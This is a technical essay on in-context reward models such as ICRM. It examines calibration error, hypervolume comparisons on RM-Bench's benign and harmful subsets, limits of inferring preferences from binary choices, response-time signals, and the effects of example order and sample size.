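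Neither ICRM nor the neural process of Kobalczyk and colleagues had such training. An earlier study, *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023), found that models trained on several families of mathematical functions follow whichever family the examples in the prompt come from. That result applies to prompts whose examples all come from one family, so experiments are needed to show how ICRM responds to a mixed set.

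### ICRM's calibration test

The later version of the ICRM paper introduces a measure called calibrated steerability. Hong and colleagues drew demonstrations from SafeRLHF and flipped a share m of the labels, using eleven values of m from 0 to 1. ICRM then compared pairs of responses to moral dilemmas, so it had to apply a chatbot safety criterion to a different kind of question. For each m, the researchers recorded the share of ICRM's decisions that followed the flipped preference.

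If the share of flipped decisions always matches the share of flipped demonstrations, for example 30% for both, the results lie on the diagonal of the plot. The calibration error, which is the average distance from this diagonal, was 0.099 with eight demonstrations and 0.076 with 64.

These figures can be compared with those of two simple strategies. A model that always follows the majority of its demonstrations flips no decisions when m is below 0.5 and all of them when m is above 0.5. If it decides by coin flip at an even split, its distances from the diagonal at the eleven mixes are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, which add up to 2.0 and average 0.182. A model that decides everything by coin flip is always at 0.5, so its distances add up to 3.0.

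| Strategy or model | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| Never follow the flipped preference | 0.500 |
| Decide by coin flip | 0.273 |
| Follow the majority | 0.182 |
| ICRM, 8 demonstrations | 0.099 |
| ICRM, 64 demonstrations | 0.076 |

ICRM is much closer to the diagonal than any of the simple strategies. Its error falls between 8 and 64 demonstrations, which is also evidence against the noise reading. Under that reading, a larger set makes the majority more decisive, so the error should move towards 0.182.

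Hong and colleagues also report that ICRM had a lower error than an ordinary language model acting as a judge. They tested four versions of ICRM, which differed in the base model and the KL penalty, and used the one with the lowest error for the other steering experiments. Choosing the best of four results probably makes ICRM look slightly better than it is, but this can't explain its lead over the judge, because all four versions had a lower error than the judge.

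Opposite mistakes can produce the same average distance. An error of 0.076 could come from a model that reacts too weakly to the mix, with flipped decisions rising in a straight line from 14% at m = 0 to 86% at m = 1. It could also come from a model that reacts too strongly, with an S-shaped curve about two fifths of the way from the diagonal to the majority rule.

Some calibration error would remain even if the response were linear, because ICRM makes mistakes on pure sets too. On SafeRLHF with 32 demonstrations, it scored 89.4% on the original labels and 88.4% on the reversed ones. A straight line between those two results has a calibration error of about 0.06.

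### How yes-or-no decisions can follow a proportion

For a given pair of responses and set of demonstrations, ICRM ranks one response above the other, so each decision either flips or doesn't. If every pair switched at the same mix ratio, the share of flipped decisions would jump from 0 to 1 at that ratio. The share can rise gradually only if pairs switch at different ratios.

Following the diagonal exactly requires switching points spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Suppose ten pairs switch at 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. When 30% of the demonstrations are flipped, the first three pairs have switched, and at 40%, the first four have.

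The spread could come from the model's own preferences. Suppose that on some pair ICRM leans towards the original label by an amount b. The demonstrations add a pull of c(1 − 2m), which is c when no labels are flipped and −c when all of them are. The decision switches when the total falls below zero:

b + c(1 − 2m) < 0, or m > 1/2 + b / (2c).

If b varies evenly between −c and c across the pairs, the switching points spread evenly from 0 to 1. With a pull four times as strong, all the pairs would switch between m = 0.375 and m = 0.625, which is close to a majority rule. With a pull a quarter as strong, 37.5% of decisions would be flipped even when no demonstrations were flipped, and only 62.5% when all of them were.

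In this simple model, the reward model is therefore well calibrated when the pull of the demonstrations matches the spread of its own leanings. The same reward model could have a different calibration error on another set of test pairs, because its leanings could be more or less spread out there. Chance can also spread the switching points if each pair gets a new random set of demonstrations, especially when the sets are small.

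The measure also doesn't record which decisions the model flips. If the strength of the model's preferences determines the order, the pairs with the weakest preference for the original label flip first. A model that flipped a random 30% of the pairs would get the same score.

### When the diagonal is the right target

If the noise reading is right and 30% of the labels are mistakes, the model should follow the other 70% on every pair, so the diagonal is the wrong target.

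The weights reading also calls for a sudden switch when the mixture comes from flipped labels. If r is the score gap under the original preference, the flipped preference has a gap of −r. The weighted sum is

(1 − m) × r + m × (−r) = (1 − 2m) × r,

which changes sign at m = 0.5 for every pair. With two separate objectives the switching points can differ, and the pair at the start of this section switches when the weight on helpfulness reaches two thirds. The share of decisions then rises gradually, but it follows the diagonal only if the margins in the test set happen to spread the switching points evenly.

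The population reading supports the diagonal most directly, but as a target for the model's probabilities rather than its decisions. If 30% of people want the flipped choice on every pair, the model should give that choice a probability of 0.30 on every pair. It still needs a rule for turning that probability into a decision. If it always picks the majority's choice, it agrees with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time. If it picks the minority's choice on any 30% of the pairs, it agrees with that person only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time.

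A developer might accept the lower figure out of fairness between groups, so that the minority's preference decides some cases. A user who had mislabelled a few examples would not want this.

It is unclear which reading Hong and colleagues intend. They base the method on the assumption that the demonstrations share one preference criterion, which fits the noise reading. But in the February version, they describe the output for a mixed set as encoding "a mixed preference", which is closer to the weights or population reading. ICRM also outputs a probability μ for each pair, so comparing μ with the mix ratio would test the population reading more directly than using the yes-or-no decisions.

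### How much the loss contributes

Hong and colleagues also measured how the calibration error depends on the training loss. They compared four models on PKU-SafeRLHF with 32 demonstrations:

| Training loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, with demonstrations in the input | 0.26 |
| ICRM without the KL penalty | 0.25 |
| ICRM with a fixed KL penalty | 0.14 |
| ICRM with the KL penalty divided by the number of demonstrations | 0.10 |

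All four models take demonstrations as input, so the comparison isolates the effect of the loss. The Beta distribution alone makes almost no difference, which makes sense because without the penalty it can narrow until ICRM's loss matches the Bradley-Terry loss. Most of the improvement comes from adding the penalty, and the rest comes from weakening it as the number of demonstrations grows.

The two models without a penalty do worse than a majority rule and only slightly better than a coin flip. They are not necessarily deciding at random, because a model that kept to the original preference until about two thirds of the demonstrations were flipped, and then switched on every pair, would have an error of 0.245.

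Since ICRM's confidence output doesn't affect which response ranks higher, the improvement must come from the utilities. Without the penalty, the gaps between utilities on familiar kinds of pairs plausibly grow until a few opposing demonstrations can no longer reverse them. Plotting the share of flipped decisions at each mix for all four models would test this, since a model whose gaps are too wide should switch late or not at all.

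## Comparing a curve with a single point

A reward model can follow the mix ratio closely and still make too many mistakes at every setting. Its trade-off curve is useful only if it compares well with the operating points that static models already reach. Hong and colleagues compared the curve with such points on the Safety domain of RM-Bench, which has separate subsets of benign and harmful prompts.

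### ICRM's trade-off curve

Each point on ICRM's curve comes from one mix of correctly labelled demonstrations, in which the share labelled "should respond" is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The researchers measured accuracy on each subset at every mix, and repeated this for several numbers of demonstrations and for both base models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. As the share of "should respond" examples increased, accuracy rose on benign prompts and fell on harmful ones.

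In the February version, the Llama model's accuracy ranged from about 20% to 100% on benign prompts and from about 75% to 100% on harmful ones. The ends of its curve, written as (benign accuracy, harmful accuracy), are therefore roughly (0.20, 1.00) and (1.00, 0.75). The model prefers a refusal on about four in five benign prompts at the first end, and the harmful answer on about one in four harmful prompts at the second. Demonstrations appear to push this model into needless refusals more easily than into harmful answers.

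The static models did slightly better than the Llama model at some points in the middle of the plot. The Qwen model matched or beat two of the three static models across most of the range. A later version of the paper still shows the static models as isolated points. It describes the Llama model as not uniformly better than the static models, and the Qwen model as competitive with or better than most of them across much of the curve.

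On the ordinary Safety score, ICRM with 64 demonstrations averaged 95.4%, above ArmoRM (92.4%) and GRM (90.0%) but just below the plain Bradley-Terry model, BTRM (96.0%). Since BTRM, a static model, judges the pairs about as well, ICRM's main advantage on this benchmark is that it offers a choice of balances.

### The hypervolume of one point

Hong and colleagues also summarize each curve by its hypervolume, the area that its points dominate. The hypervolume rose by 4% as they added demonstrations, and it was consistently higher for Qwen than for Llama. In the February version, they wrote that static models have no meaningful hypervolume, but they removed this statement from the later version.

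A single point has a hypervolume. *Faster Computation of Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (2014) gives the usual definition, in which each point contributes a box that extends to the reference point. With the reference point at (0, 0), the area of a single point's box is the product of the two accuracies. *HMAMP* (2024), a paper on designing antimicrobial peptides, uses the term "inclusive hypervolume" for the hypervolume of a single point.

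*RewardBench* lists separate accuracies for static models on the two halves of XSTest, a set of prompts for detecting exaggerated caution. All of RM-Bench's benign prompts and some of its harmful ones also come from XSTest.

| Static model | Should refuse | Should respond | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-RM-34B | 97.4% | 93.6% | 0.91 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 98.1% | 92.0% | 0.90 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 97.4% | 89.2% | 0.87 |
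| Starling-RM-7B-alpha | 96.1% | 85.6% | 0.82 |

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and their hypervolumes depend heavily on the choice of harmful prompts. For example, on Do-Not-Answer, another of RM-Bench's sources, Starling-RM-34B ranked the refusal first only 61.8% of the time. That would give a hypervolume of 0.58 when combined with its 93.6% on benign prompts.

The overall Safety scores of the three static models in the ICRM paper allow a rough estimate of the product of their accuracies on benign and harmful prompts. BTRM's error rate is 4%. If all the errors fell on the 157 benign prompts, its accuracy there would be 89% and the product 0.89. If they all fell on the 284 harmful prompts, the product would be 0.94. The same calculation puts ArmoRM between 0.79 and 0.88, and GRM between 0.72 and 0.84. This assumes that every prompt counts equally in the Safety score, but all three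 models would stay within these ranges if the two subsets counted equally instead.

Hong and colleagues may have meant that a hypervolume is supposed to describe a range of options, which a static model doesn't offer. That is a fair reason to interpret a static model's hypervolume differently, but leaving it out removes the baseline readers need to tell how much of ICRM's hypervolume a single good setting would achieve.

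### More settings, more area

In the earlier example of a frozen model with an offset for refusals, the middle point alone has a hypervolume of 0.64, and the three points together have 0.88. The model's scores are the same in both cases, so the extra 0.24 comes entirely from letting someone change the threshold.

*The Hypervolume Indicator* (2020), a survey, describes hypervolume as non-decreasing, so adding a point can never lower it. It is also submodular, which means that a new point adds less area the more points there already are. A comparison between a model tested at five settings and a model tested at one therefore favours the first. Comparing PARM's hypervolume with GenARM's is less of a problem because both methods have a setting to vary.

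Hypervolume is attractive because, according to the same survey, a set of points that strictly dominates another always has the larger hypervolume. Strict dominance means that the first set matches or beats every point in the second and the reverse is not true. However, a larger hypervolume does not imply dominance. For example, suppose a steerable model has only two settings, (1.0, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.0), and a static model is at (0.8, 0.8). The steerable model has the larger area, 0.75 against 0.64, but neither dominates the other, and someone who needs a decent result on both subsets would choose the static one.

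This comparison also depends on the reference point. Measured from (0.5, 0.5), the accuracy of random guessing, the steerable model's hypervolume is 0 and the static model's is 0.09, so the order reverses. *Expected Hypervolume Maximization for Multiobjective Optimization under Uncertainties* (2026) recommends a reference point that every point on the true Pareto frontier dominates, so that the true frontier gets the highest possible value. The corner (0, 0) is the natural choice under that rule, because a steerable model may drop below 50% on one subset, as the Llama model does. However, much of the area measured from (0, 0) lies in a region no better than guessing.

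For example, a system that chooses at random between always complying and always refusing has a hypervolume of 0.375 when measured at five evenly spaced probabilities, with expected accuracies running from (0, 1) through (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0). A static model that is right 60% of the time on both subsets has a hypervolume of 0.36, even though its output depends on the question and the random system's does not.

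Random variation also inflates the hypervolume of a curve. Suppose a model's true accuracies are (0.90, 0.90) whatever the mix ratio, so it can't be steered. Three tests with different random demonstrations might give (0.87, 0.93), (0.90, 0.90) and (0.93, 0.87). Together these have a hypervolume of 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the true point, because a chance increase in one accuracy adds area and the decrease in the other doesn't subtract any.

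The standard deviation of ICRM's Safety accuracy across seeds was 15.4 points with one demonstration, 4.1 with 32 and 0.5 with 64. Because this variation shrank as demonstrations were added, it probably doesn't explain why the hypervolume grew. If anything, it would have inflated the hypervolume for small sets of demonstrations.

### When the area is almost 1

For RM-Bench, Hong and colleagues report a hypervolume as high as 0.99. From a value this close to 1, we can infer more about the best setting than about the length of the curve. If no setting scored above 90% on both subsets, no box could reach into the top right square, which runs from 0.9 to 1 on both axes. That square has an area of 0.01, so the hypervolume could not exceed 0.99. A model with a hypervolume of 0.99 must therefore have a setting that is right at least 90% of the time on both subsets. With a hypervolume of 0.98, the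 guaranteed level is 86%.

These are worst cases. If the best setting were only (0.90, 0.90), reaching 0.99 would require other settings with 100% accuracy on one subset and 90% on the other. A single setting at (0.995, 0.995) would also give 0.99, with no trade-off left to steer.

In either case, a user whose setting is right on nearly all benign prompts and nearly all harmful ones has no reason to give up correct refusals for more answers, because doing so would gain at most a few points. The subsets that Hong and colleagues call "conflicting" conflict only for a model that can't tell harmful prompts from benign ones.

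The long stretches of the curve add almost no area. On the February plot, the Llama model's setting at (1.00, 0.75) has a hypervolume of 0.75 by itself. Including the opposite end, (0.20, 1.00), adds a strip 0.20 wide and 0.25 high, which increases the hypervolume by only 0.05, even though the model's balance moves across most of the plot between these two settings.

Hong and colleagues take the rise in hypervolume with more demonstrations as a sign that the range of attainable trade-offs expands. The hypervolume would also grow if the range stayed the same and the middle settings became more accurate, which is quite likely because a larger balanced set contains more examples of both answering and refusing. Reporting both the hypervolume and the largest product reached at any single setting would separate the two effects. In the offset example, the hypervolume is 0.88 and the largest product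 is 0.64.

### When every pair conflicts

When two objectives conflict on every pair, all the operating points lie on one diagonal and the hypervolume cannot exceed 0.5. Reaching 0.5 would take infinitely many settings. Hypervolume also no longer measures how well the model judges, because only the points' positions on the diagonal can vary.

Most collections of pairs are somewhere in between. If a share c of the pairs conflict, and the model is always right on the rest, its best possible frontier is a straight line from (1 − c, 1) to (1, 1 − c). The line cuts a triangle off the corner of the square, so the highest possible hypervolume is

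1 − c²/2.

A modest amount of conflict barely lowers the ceiling. It is 0.98 if a fifth of the pairs conflict, 0.875 if half do, and 0.5 if all do.

The later version of the ICRM paper gives a hypervolume of 0.40 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Ji and colleagues collected separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, so researchers can extract very different test sets from this dataset. *Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment* (2025), for example, used only benign entries on which the preference and safety objectives agree, which left 9,733 of about 83,400. The highest possible hypervolume would be 1 on those pairs and 0.5 on a test set of only the pairs where the objectives disagree.

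Hong and colleagues do not specify which pairs the 0.40 refers to. If half of the pairs conflicted, 0.40 would be a bad result, because a static model that always chose the more helpful response on the conflicting pairs and was right on all the others would be at (1.0, 0.5), with a hypervolume of 0.50.

If all the pairs conflict, 0.40 is close to the maximum. Five settings can reach 0.417 at most, as these calculations for five evenly spaced mix ratios show:

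| Behaviour when every pair conflicts | Hypervolume |
|---|---|
| Fixed balance of 87.2% and 12.8%, like BTRM on original and reversed SafeRLHF labels | 0.11 |
| Best possible fixed balance, 50% and 50% | 0.25 |
| Follow the majority of the demonstrations, with a coin flip at an even split | 0.25 |
| Match the mix ratio exactly | 0.375 |
| Straight line between ICRM's results on the original and reversed SafeRLHF labels | 0.41 |
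| Best possible with five settings | 0.417 |

Full conflict is the more plausible reading. Hong and colleagues' other steering tests on this dataset reverse the labels, so the original and reversed labels conflict on every pair. ICRM's accuracies on the two versions are 89.4% and 88.4%. If its decisions shifted evenly between them, the hypervolume would be about 0.41, which is very close to the reported figure.

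On this reading, the 0.40 shows that ICRM's demonstrations move it along the diagonal in reasonably even steps, which no static model with a fixed decision rule can do. It doesn't show that the model judges responses well, because a system that never read the responses and followed the reversed label with probability equal to the mix ratio would average 0.375.

The table also shows an odd incentive, because a model that matches the mix ratio exactly scores lower than one that always stops short of the extremes. The points (0, 1) and (1, 0) have no area, so following a pure set of demonstrations perfectly adds nothing to the score. To reach 0.417, a model has to go against pure sets on one pair in six. For conflicting pairs, calibrated steerability is the better measure, despite its own problems, because it at least gives a full score for following a pure set.

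### Conditions for a fair comparison

The static model should share ICRM's base model and training data so that the comparison isolates the value of steering. Not all the static models on the plot do. The larger Bradley-Terry model in Hong and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment was trained on the same preference data as ICRM but has a different base model. Their comparison of training losses is better controlled, but every model in it receives demonstrations, so it doesn't test whether a user needs them.

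The static model should also have an offset, so that one curve is compared with another. This would be easy on RM-Bench, because a text search would find many of the responses that need the offset. Liu and colleagues produced needless refusals of benign prompts by instructing GPT-4o to begin them with "I'm sorry, I can't help with that". Suppose BTRM's point is (0.96, 0.96) and two other offsets gave (0.90, 1.00) and (1.00, 0.90). The hypervolume of these three points would be 0.99, equal to ICRM's highest reported figure. The two extra points are invented, but they are plausible for a model with so few errors. Hong and colleagues include no such curve for the static model.

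Both models should learn from the same labelled examples. ICRM's demonstrations come from RM-Bench, so its input includes examples of the benchmark's correct and incorrect responses, while the static models get none. GPT-4o wrote the benchmark's needless refusals under the instruction, and they tend to share an opening and an explanation. It wrote the correct refusals of harmful prompts without that instruction. A model given examples of both might learn to distinguish them by their wording and largely ignore the prompt. Swapping the refusals between the subsets, with the details adapted to the new prompts, would reveal this shortcut. The static model could use the same 64 pairs to choose its offset, which needs few examples because it is a single number.

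The offset or mix ratio should be chosen on separate data, because picking the one with the best test score makes a model look better than it will be in use. ICRM avoids this problem fairly well. Its five mix ratios are evenly spaced and were fixed without regard to the results, and the researchers picked their preferred version of the model by its calibration on moral dilemmas, not on RM-Bench. A user who wants a particular balance would still need some extra pairs to find the mix ratio that produces it.

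Most users care about one region of the plot, so the comparison should hold accuracy on one objective fixed and look at the other. Of the invented models in the first section, the steerable one has the larger hypervolume, 0.873 against 0.765 for the static one at (0.85, 0.90). But to reach 85% on benign prompts, the steerable model has to switch randomly between its settings at (0.80, 0.90) and (0.95, 0.70), using the first two thirds of the time. Its accuracy on harmful prompts is then 83%, seven points below the static model's. Readers can attempt this comparison by eye on Hong and colleagues' plots, where the static models' slight advantage over the Llama curve is a result of this kind. The paper's summary figures are all areas, so they don't show this advantage.

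The results need error bars. Hong and colleagues report standard deviations over four seeds for accuracy on RM-Bench but not for the hypervolumes of 0.99 and 0.40. The right procedure is to compute a hypervolume for each seed and then average them, because pooling the points from all seeds would combine the lucky results and inflate the hypervolume. With 157 benign prompts, an accuracy of 95% has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so differences of one or two percentage points between a curve and a static model could easily be chance.

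## What limits movement along the curve

Changing the examples does not always produce the balance a user wants. Sometimes the examples lack the necessary information, which no reward model could supply. In other cases the examples contain the information but the model cannot use it because of its design or training, so a better model would help. The number of examples is also limited, because someone has to collect them and they have to fit into the model's input.

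### Pairs on which the objectives agree

Suppose some users care only about helpfulness and others only about honesty, and a reward model has to infer which kind a user is from their choices. If the more helpful of two responses is also the more honest, both kinds of user choose it, so the choice doesn't show which criterion the user applied.

Kobalczyk and colleagues calculate how often one choice is enough. In their simulation, each response has a helpfulness score and an honesty score, which follow normal distributions with correlation ρ. Half the users always choose by one score and half by the other. An ideal observer sees one choice and names the user's criterion. If the pair conflicts, the observer is always right. If it doesn't, the observer has to guess and is wrong half the time. The error rate is therefore half the share of pairs that agree, which comes to

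error = 1/4 + arcsin(ρ) / (2π).

The same reasoning gives the error after several independent choices, because the observer has to guess only if none of the pairs conflicts:

| Correlation | Conflicting pairs | Error after 1 choice | After 5 choices | After 10 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 1.6% | 0.05% |
| 0.7 | 25% | 37% | 12% | 2.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 43% | 23% | 11% |
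| 1 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Correlation between objectives mostly increases the number of examples needed to identify the criterion. Identifying it is impossible only when the correlation is exactly 1, and in that case both criteria always lead to the same judgment.

Mistaking the criterion does not change the verdict on pairs where the objectives agree. If a quarter of all pairs conflict, an observer who has seen one choice is wrong about the criterion 37% of the time, but being wrong reverses the verdict only on the conflicting quarter, so accuracy falls by about 9 points. It falls much further if the examples are ordinary pairs and the pairs to be judged all conflict.

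Kobalczyk and colleagues tested this combination on the helpfulness and honesty ratings in UltraFeedback. They trained three versions of their neural process, on data in which 50%, 75% or 100% of the pairs conflicted. They then varied the share of conflicting pairs among the examples and measured accuracy only on conflicting pairs. All three versions became less accurate as fewer of the examples conflicted. The version trained at 50% was clearly worse than the other two, perhaps because a model can fit agreeing pairs without learning to tell users apart. However, the three training sets were the same size, so the 50% set also contained half as many conflicting pairs as the 100% set, and the experiment doesn't show whether the share or the number matters.

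A user who weighs both objectives is harder to identify, because even a conflicting pair gives only a bound on the weight. In an earlier example, response B led by 2 on helpfulness and response A by 3 on harmlessness, so a user who chooses B must weight helpfulness above 0.6. If the user never makes mistakes, ten more pairs with the same margins only give the same bound again.

Pairs with different margins narrow the range of possible weights. A pair that switches at 0.5 halves the range, and a second pair that switches at 0.25 or 0.75, depending on the first answer, halves it again. Seven pairs chosen this way locate the weight to within 0.01. Seven random pairs, with switching points equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, would leave a range of about 0.22 on average. Kobalczyk and colleagues suggest research on selecting the most informative pairs, which would help with both kinds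 of user.

### Preferences unlike those in training

Even informative examples may not be enough if the model can't infer the right preferences from them. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) prove in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that one simple kind of model will always have some error on some users' preferences, no matter how many binary choices it is given. A binary choice records which response the user preferred but not how strongly.

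In their setting, a list of numbers called features describes each response, and a user's reward is a weighted sum of the features. For each example, let d be the first response's features minus the second's. Let z be +1 if the user chose the first response and −1 if the user chose the second. The model is a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism by which language models combine information from different parts of their input. In effect, it estimates the user's weights as

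estimated weights = Uᵀ × (average of z × d over the examples).

Training sets the matrix U, which then stays the same for every user. As the number of examples grows, the average approaches what Sun and colleagues call the preference moment. For a user with weights θ, this is

μ(θ) = E[ tanh(d·θ / 2) × d ],

where E is the average over pairs and tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. A user's weights can be arbitrarily large, but the moment levels off, so multiplying it by a fixed matrix can't recover the weights of every user.

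The proof uses a single feature, and the difference d is always 1 or −1. The moment is then tanh(θ/2). Sun and colleagues take a population whose moments are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The best multiplier for this population is about 2.6. (The published proof misplaces a factor of two and shows only that the multiplier is below 6, but this is enough for the theorem.) For a response that is better by 1, the model makes these predictions:

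| User's weight | True probability of choosing it | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 8 | over 0.99 | 0.93 |

The prediction is accurate for a weight near 2 and never rises above 0.93. But it is above 0.5 whenever the true probability is, so the model ranks every pair correctly in this example. The prediction can be inaccurate even for users in the training population. About one in 400 of them has a weight above 6, the range the proof relies on.

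With more than one feature, the levelling-off can also change rankings. Suppose a user puts a weight of 6 on helpfulness and 2 on honesty, and each example pair differs by 1 on only one of these features. The two parts of the moment are then proportional to tanh(3) and tanh(1), or 0.995 and 0.762, so the 3 to 1 ratio between the weights shrinks to 1.3 to 1.

Suppose a new response is better by 1 on helpfulness and worse by 2 on honesty. The user prefers it by 6 − 4 = 2, but a model that multiplies both parts by the same number gives it a margin of 0.995 − 2 × 0.762, or about −0.53. The model weights helpfulness and honesty much more evenly than the user does, and more examples of the same kind don't correct this.

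### Whether binary choices hide the strength of a preference

Sun and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion than the theorem supports, and it is wrong under their own assumptions. They write that adapting to unseen users from binary choices is "fundamentally impossible", even with expressive architectures and unlimited data, because the choices record only the direction of a preference, not its strength.

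The strength of a preference can be inferred from many choices, though not from one. In the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap between two responses follows from how often a user picks the better one. A rate of 73% corresponds to a gap of 1, and 95% to a gap of 3. With a single feature that differs by 1 or −1, the weight is log((1 + μ) / (1 − μ)), where μ is the moment, so a moment of 0.905 gives a weight of 3.

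For several features, the proof that choices determine the weights uses the function

A(θ) = E[ 2 log cosh(d·θ / 2) ].

The gradient of this function equals the preference moment. If the features have full rank, as Sun and colleagues assume in their other theorems, the differences between responses vary in every direction and the function has positive curvature in every direction. The function is then strictly convex, so it never has the same gradient at two different points. Users with different weights therefore have different moments, and an unlimited supply of binary choices determines the weights exactly.

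The failure that Sun and colleagues prove comes from the linear read-out, which multiplies the moment by a fixed matrix. The limit is architectural, as it is for the weighted sum, which misses some compromises at every setting. A nonlinear read-out, such as the neural process's decoder network, could in principle reverse the levelling-off. The theorem doesn't cover ICRM, whose base models have many nonlinear layers. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is limited to linear attention.

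Strong preferences are hard to measure from a small sample. Users with weights of 6 and 7.6 choose the better response 99.75% and 99.95% of the time, so a few hundred choices would not be enough to tell them apart reliably.

### Adding response times

People tend to decide faster when they strongly prefer one option, so response times can reveal the strength of a preference more directly. Sun and colleagues use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries. In this model,

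score gap = ½ × (average of z) / (average response time).

At a gap of 2, the average of z is 0.762 and the average time is 0.19 in the model's units. The ratio of these averages is proportional to the gap, so a linear read-out is enough.

These averages require several people with the same preferences to answer the same question. In the theorem on response times, part of the error bound shrinks only as the number of such people grows, so more examples from one person wouldn't guarantee an accurate result.

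In a simulation, Sun and colleagues trained a linear-attention model and GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, on users from two clusters. They then tested both models on new users from those clusters and on users from a third cluster not used in training.

| Model and input | Accuracy on familiar preferences | Accuracy on unfamiliar preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention, choices only | 0.936 | 0.783 |
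| GPT-2, choices only | 0.925 | 0.694 |
| Linear attention, with response times | 0.878 | 0.891 |
| GPT-2, with response times | 0.905 | 0.875 |

Using response times nearly eliminated the gap for GPT-2 but lowered its score on familiar preferences by two points. But the theorem doesn't explain the original drop well, because GPT-2 has nonlinear layers and still lost 23 points, compared with 15 for the linear model. The narrow training population is a more likely cause. With only two clusters, a model can do well by working out which one a user belongs to, and this doesn't help with users from a third cluster.

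The response-time versions also had a different training target, the ratio of choice to time, which includes the strength of each preference. Part of the benefit could come from that extra information. Training a choices-only model on a much wider range of users would show how much of the drop remains.

The other experiment used data from 42 people who chose between pairs of snack gambles, each of which gave one of two foods at random. Sun and colleagues set aside a small group of participants as the unfamiliar users and trained GPT-2 on the rest.

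| Input | Familiar or unfamiliar | 4 examples | 8 examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | Familiar | 0.606 | 0.679 | 0.675 |
| Choices only | Unfamiliar | 0.581 | 0.625 | 0.631 |
| With response times | Familiar | 0.633 | 0.681 | 0.710 |
| With response times | Unfamiliar | 0.605 | 0.667 | 0.705 |

With 16 examples, response times raised accuracy on unfamiliar users by 7.4 points and cut their disadvantage from 4.4 points to 0.5. With four examples, the disadvantage stayed at about 3 points. The drop for unfamiliar users was much smaller than in the simulation, perhaps partly because the features were each participant's own ratings of the foods. These ratings already described what each person liked, so the model had to learn only how they turned into choices.

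Response times would be harder to use with chatbot answers, because the time someone takes to compare two long answers depends on reading time as well as on how strongly they prefer one. Sun and colleagues note that response times may be difficult to measure reliably, and suggest looking for other signals of preference strength.

### What the base model can judge

Even when the examples make the criterion clear, the reward model has to be able to apply it. The results that Hong and colleagues report for RM-Bench show how much this varies between domains:

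| Domain | ICRM, 1 demonstration | ICRM, 64 demonstrations | Static Bradley-Terry model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 85.6% | 95.4% | 96.0% |
| Chat | 48.2% | 70.1% | 69.3% |
| Math | 58.0% | 62.1% | 62.1% |
| Code | 50.2% | 55.4% | 53.2% |

ICRM can learn from examples to prefer correct solutions to mathematics problems, but the examples can't show which of two solutions to a new problem is correct. In Code, ICRM scores only about 5 points above guessing with 64 demonstrations. The static model does no better, so the weakness is probably in judging code rather than in reading examples.

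On a plot of two objectives, the base model's judgement limits how high the curve can lie. The base model also affects how far the curve extends, and the Llama version of ICRM covers a wider range. For a given number of examples, the ends of the curve normally come from sets in which every example favours the same objective, since no mix can be more one-sided. To go further, a user needs a different model or more examples. ICRM matched the reversed SafeRLHF labels much more often with 32 demonstrations than with one.

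### The order of the examples

Reordering a set of independent examples does not change the information they contain, so any effect on the scores is a flaw in the model. *Order Matters* (2025) found that accuracy varied almost as much when the same examples were reordered as when different ones were chosen, by an average of 0.0197 and 0.0225 respectively. Smaller models were slightly more sensitive, which matters for ICRM because its base models have only 3 and 4 billion parameters. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) cites a larger effect from 2022 research, in which reordering alone moved accuracy by about 15%.

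Whether adding examples reduces sensitivity to their order depends on the task. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports accuracy across five random orders of the same examples. As the number of examples grew, the variation in accuracy stayed low in classification tasks but increased in reasoning tasks with worked solutions. The two kinds of task were tested on different Qwen models, so the difference may be partly due to the model. Judging whether an answer is safe resembles classification, while judging a mathematical argument may be closer to the reasoning tasks.

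*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) traces the effect inside language models. In prompts with 12 examples, attention weighted later positions more heavily, and the last got roughly 1.6 to 2.3 times the weight of the first. Other parts of the network offset this difference, so reordering the examples did not change the average result. Reordering could still affect individual prompts, because those effects can cancel out in an average.

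The same study fine-tuned Qwen3-4B for 400 steps on prompts with many examples, and the offsetting parts became no stronger. ICRM's training was about as short, at 512 updates, and one of its base models is a version of Qwen3-4B, so training on demonstrations may have left any order effect in place. Hong and colleagues could test this by scoring the same pairs with the same demonstrations in several orders.

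An operator can reduce the effect by averaging the model's predicted probabilities over several random orders, but five orders take about five times as much computation.

### How precisely a few examples can set the ratio

Four examples allow only five mix ratios: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. A user who wants 10% has to choose between 0% and 25%, or collect more examples.

Random selection adds further error. If someone draws eight examples from a large pool in which 25% favour helpfulness, the expected number is two, but only 31% of such sets contain exactly two. About 10% contain none, and 11% contain at least four. The standard deviation of the share is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 8), or about 15 percentage points. Larger sets vary less but leave less room for each example in ICRM's input, which Hong and colleagues limited to 16,384 tokens:

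| Examples | Step between possible ratios | Standard deviation around 25% | Most tokens per example, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 points | 22 points | 4,096 |
| 8 | 12.5 points | 15 points | 2,048 |
| 16 | 6.3 points | 11 points | 1,024 |
| 64 | 1.6 points | 5 points | 256 |

A developer who builds the set by hand can avoid the random error by fixing the number of examples of each kind. This isn't possible when the examples are a sample of real choices whose proportions the model is supposed to reflect. For example, if a quarter of the population supports a policy, the votes of eight people may not reflect that share.

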